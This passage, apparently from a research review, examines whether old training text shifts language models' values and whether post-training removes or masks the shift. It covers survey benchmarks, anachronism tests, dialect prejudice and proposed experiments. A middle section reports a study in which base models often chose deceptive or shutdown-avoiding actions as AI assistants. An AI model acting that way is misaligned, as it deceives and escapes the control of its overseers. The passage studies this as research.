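| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | +0.043 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | +0.085 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | about 57% | 68% | +0.118 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | about 57% | 56% | 0.000 |

The last two columns use different groups, the ten countries with a clear direction of change and all 40 countries respectively.

Imprecision alone could produce much of these lags, even if older text were not holding the models back. A model can't match a survey later than the latest one, so random errors always increase the lag. A model that picked one of each country's surveys at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind on average and would match the latest about 30% of the time. Claude was 0.97 surveys behind and matched the latest 36% of the time, which is not far from chance. Gemini and Qwen, at 0.67 and 0.69 surveys behind, did clearly better. When the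 researchers averaged the distances across countries, the latest survey fitted every model best.

The evidence on change is firmer. When the questions named each survey year, the models' answers for most countries shifted in broadly the right direction but not far enough. For the ten countries with a clear trend, the answers typically shifted by 45 to 68% of the real change. For four countries that had hardly changed, the models' answers tended to show change that hadn't happened. Only Gemini consistently matched both the timing and the general direction of changes in a country's values. Answers were no closer to the latest survey's results when the question named that survey's year than when it named no year.

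Reversals were the hardest changes to reproduce. Values in Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had moved one way and then turned back sharply. Four models were tested on each country, and only 7 of the 24 attempts turned sharply at the right survey. Only 4 of those 7 also covered at least half the real distance. Claude turned at the right time for Zimbabwe but covered only 19% of the distance. A model that projects every society's values in one direction would be unreliable on norms that have returned.

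The models' errors on the map don't consistently match older values. Most of the countries had moved towards self-expression, so a model relying on old information should place them too far towards survival. Claude, GPT and Qwen instead placed them too far towards self-expression, and Gemini had no significant bias on this axis. On the other axis, Claude, GPT and Gemini did place countries slightly too far towards tradition, while Qwen placed them too far towards secular values.

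All of these answers describe other people's values. A model could describe the values Jordanians held in 2007 exactly and never apply them to a user's question. Daryani and colleagues also asked the questions without naming a country, but they still asked about "a population of adults", so these answers also don't show which values the models apply themselves.

### Modern values read into the past

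Overstating tolerance is one form of a more general error, in which a model attributes the outlook of its recent training data to people from another time or place. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can detect this error. The model must answer 866 questions, drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, as a particular kind of writer would have.

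One test question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the viewpoint of the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu in 1922. In his own text, Basu gives much of the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 colonial commission, credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic, so a model can't pick the right one if it has learned only what people thought at the time.

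On tasks that require writing a passage in context, an authentic answer scores about 90 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4.1 scored 44 and GPT-5.6 scored 72. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6. The tuned version of Talkie scored 33, partly because it follows complex instructions poorly.

The strongest models now imitate a period's style well, usually to within a few years of the target date. Their remaining errors tend to exaggerate the differences between the past and the present. In nineteenth-century dialogue, for example, characters say "thee" and "thou" where real speakers would not, and women are implausibly pious. These errors reflect a modern view of the past and make old norms look stronger than they were. A current model's answers when asked to speak as a Victorian are therefore not a reliable measure of what it learned from Victorian text.

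Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text made its writing much harder to tell from real period writing, raising its authenticity score from 12 to 88. Its score for writing in context rose from 44 to 54, but its score for filling in missing text fell from 66 to 39. A fine-tuned model can sound like its sources while getting worse at reasoning about them, which is another reason for caution with models trained on the novels of one decade.

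People also find anachronism hard to judge. In a 2025 study that Underwood and colleagues draw on, readers could pick out the authentic passage when they saw it beside an imitation, but were less reliable when they saw only one passage. Graders checking a model's account of old norms should therefore compare it with real text from the period.

### How small a share of text can shift a model

None of this shows whether old text in a mixed corpus changes a model's own judgements. Testing that directly would mean training otherwise identical models on different shares of old text and comparing their judgements. No published study appears to have done this. Luo and colleagues state that they did not systematically study the mixing ratios of their historical sources.

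In the closest controlled experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the documents that describe how AI systems behave. They then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action was in line with its developers' intentions and the other was not, for example because it involved deception or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often models chose the bad action before post-training.

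| Training data | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A 1% share was enough to change the models' choices greatly, but only in one direction. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. If the same is true of norms, a developer might gain more from adding text that applies the current norm than from deleting text that asserts the old one.

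That inference needs caution because the added documents were synthetic and covered the test scenarios closely, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind for a typical scenario. They also described AI assistants, the role the models then had to play. Old newspapers describe other people, usually in passing, so a 1% share of them would probably have a weaker effect.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show in *Social Priors* that descriptions of other people can also affect how a model judges people. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The documents covered the same tasks, but in one version the users mostly wanted to help others and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The model trained on the exploitative version attributed bad motives to 78% of ordinary, harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for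 the other models. It also expressed less trust in people generally. Stated beliefs about users shifted even when the hostile documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning tokens.

This complicates the distinction between asserting and reporting documents. The articles reported, as an established finding, that users behave badly. The model became distrustful even though the articles did not recommend distrust. A thousand neutral reports that employers in the 1930s dismissed married women might likewise affect a model's hiring choices, although clear dates could limit the effect. Like the decade-by-decade novels, the articles came at the end of training, so they probably influenced the model more than they would have in pretraining.

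### Does post-training remove old values or cover them?

If old text shifts a base model's values, post-training might erase the shift or merely stop the model from expressing it. Direct questions can't distinguish the two. The shift is gone only if it also disappears from choices and probabilities that post-training did not target.

In the experiment on AI behaviour, identical post-training narrowed the differences between models, but a large one remained. With a system prompt that encouraged good conduct, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad conduct early on may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. So a developer can't assume that more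 text asserting an old norm always produces a worse assistant.

In a small test on real historical text, *Chronologic* compared Talkie's base model, its tuned version and the base version of its modern twin. The test checked whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

| Model | Filling in text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
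| Talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie, tuned | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

The twin's low scores show how strongly the age of the text affects the probabilities a model assigns. Tuning removed little of Talkie's advantage in the first two columns. However, these probabilities depend on style as well as content, and few of the questions require a moral judgement. Talkie's tuning also relied partly on old books, so ordinary post-training could change a model much more.

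The best-known evidence that post-training can hide an attitude comes from research on racial prejudice. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared models' responses to African American English and to standard American English with the same meaning. According to a summary by Abdullah and Orji (2026) in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, most of the models linked African American English with more negative traits than any survey of Americans' stereotypes since the 1930s had recorded. They were more favourable when the prompt named the speakers' race. Training on human feedback widened that gap by improving the answers about race but not the responses to dialect.

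Newer models behave in a similar way. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and all of them rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. The pattern was much less uniform when names indicated race. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on housing decisions. On average, the models gave the word "shady" a 74% higher probability as a description of a potential neighbour who spoke the dialect than of one who made the same statements in standard English.

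These results are good evidence that a model can give acceptable answers to direct questions while making prejudiced associations elsewhere, but weak evidence about the influence of old documents. Prejudice against the dialect is also common in current text, and none of these studies traced the models' prejudice to the date of the training data. Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar spelling and grammar. In the housing study, the effects were only modestly larger than those from trivial differences such as liking red or blue, and the models linked negative words most with the kinds of English they predicted least accurately.

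Post-training can also change some attitudes and not others. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) measured how positively models wrote about different religious groups, compared with Christianity. In all five pairs of base and tuned models, tuning narrowed the gap for Islam (from −0.16 to +0.05 in Mistral 7B) but widened the gap for atheism (from −0.72 to −0.88 in the same model). Positive wording is a crude measure of attitude, but the contrast suggests that a developer should test each norm in the register separately, since success with one is weak evidence of success with another.

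### An experiment with controlled shares of old text

A simple first step would be to run the twelve moral items on both versions of Talkie and on the modern twin. Comparing the two base models would remove the differences in size and architecture that make the contrast with GPT-5.5 hard to interpret. It would not completely isolate the effect of the text's age, because Talkie learned from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models learn 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions, and about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning.

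Talkie and its twin also represent only the extremes, all old text and ordinary web text. To learn what happens in between, a developer would train the same model several times, replacing, say, 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of its text with documents that assert old norms. These documents should replace modern writing of the same kind and quality, so that the models differ as little as possible except in values. Separate runs should use documents that only report the old norms, given what happened with the descriptions of AI users.

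For each model, the developer would calculate an average score over many questions:

J = average of [log p(current verdict) − log p(old verdict)]

The effect of a share s of old text is E(s) = J(0) − J(s). After giving every model the same post-training, the developer would measure the effect again and calculate how much of it remains:

R = E(s) after post-training / E(s) before

Suppose that 5% of old text lowers J by 0.6 in the base model, both on direct questions and in hiring choices. If the effect after post-training is 0.1 on direct questions but 0.5 in hiring choices, R is 17% for the first measure and 83% for the second. Post-training would have hidden most of the shift on direct questions while leaving most of it in hiring choices. If R were close to zero on both, the developer could be more confident that the old norm had lost its influence.

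Such experiments take a lot of computing. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But adding the good examples only during the last 10% of training produced most of their benefit, so a developer could start from one shared base model and vary the old text only in that final part.
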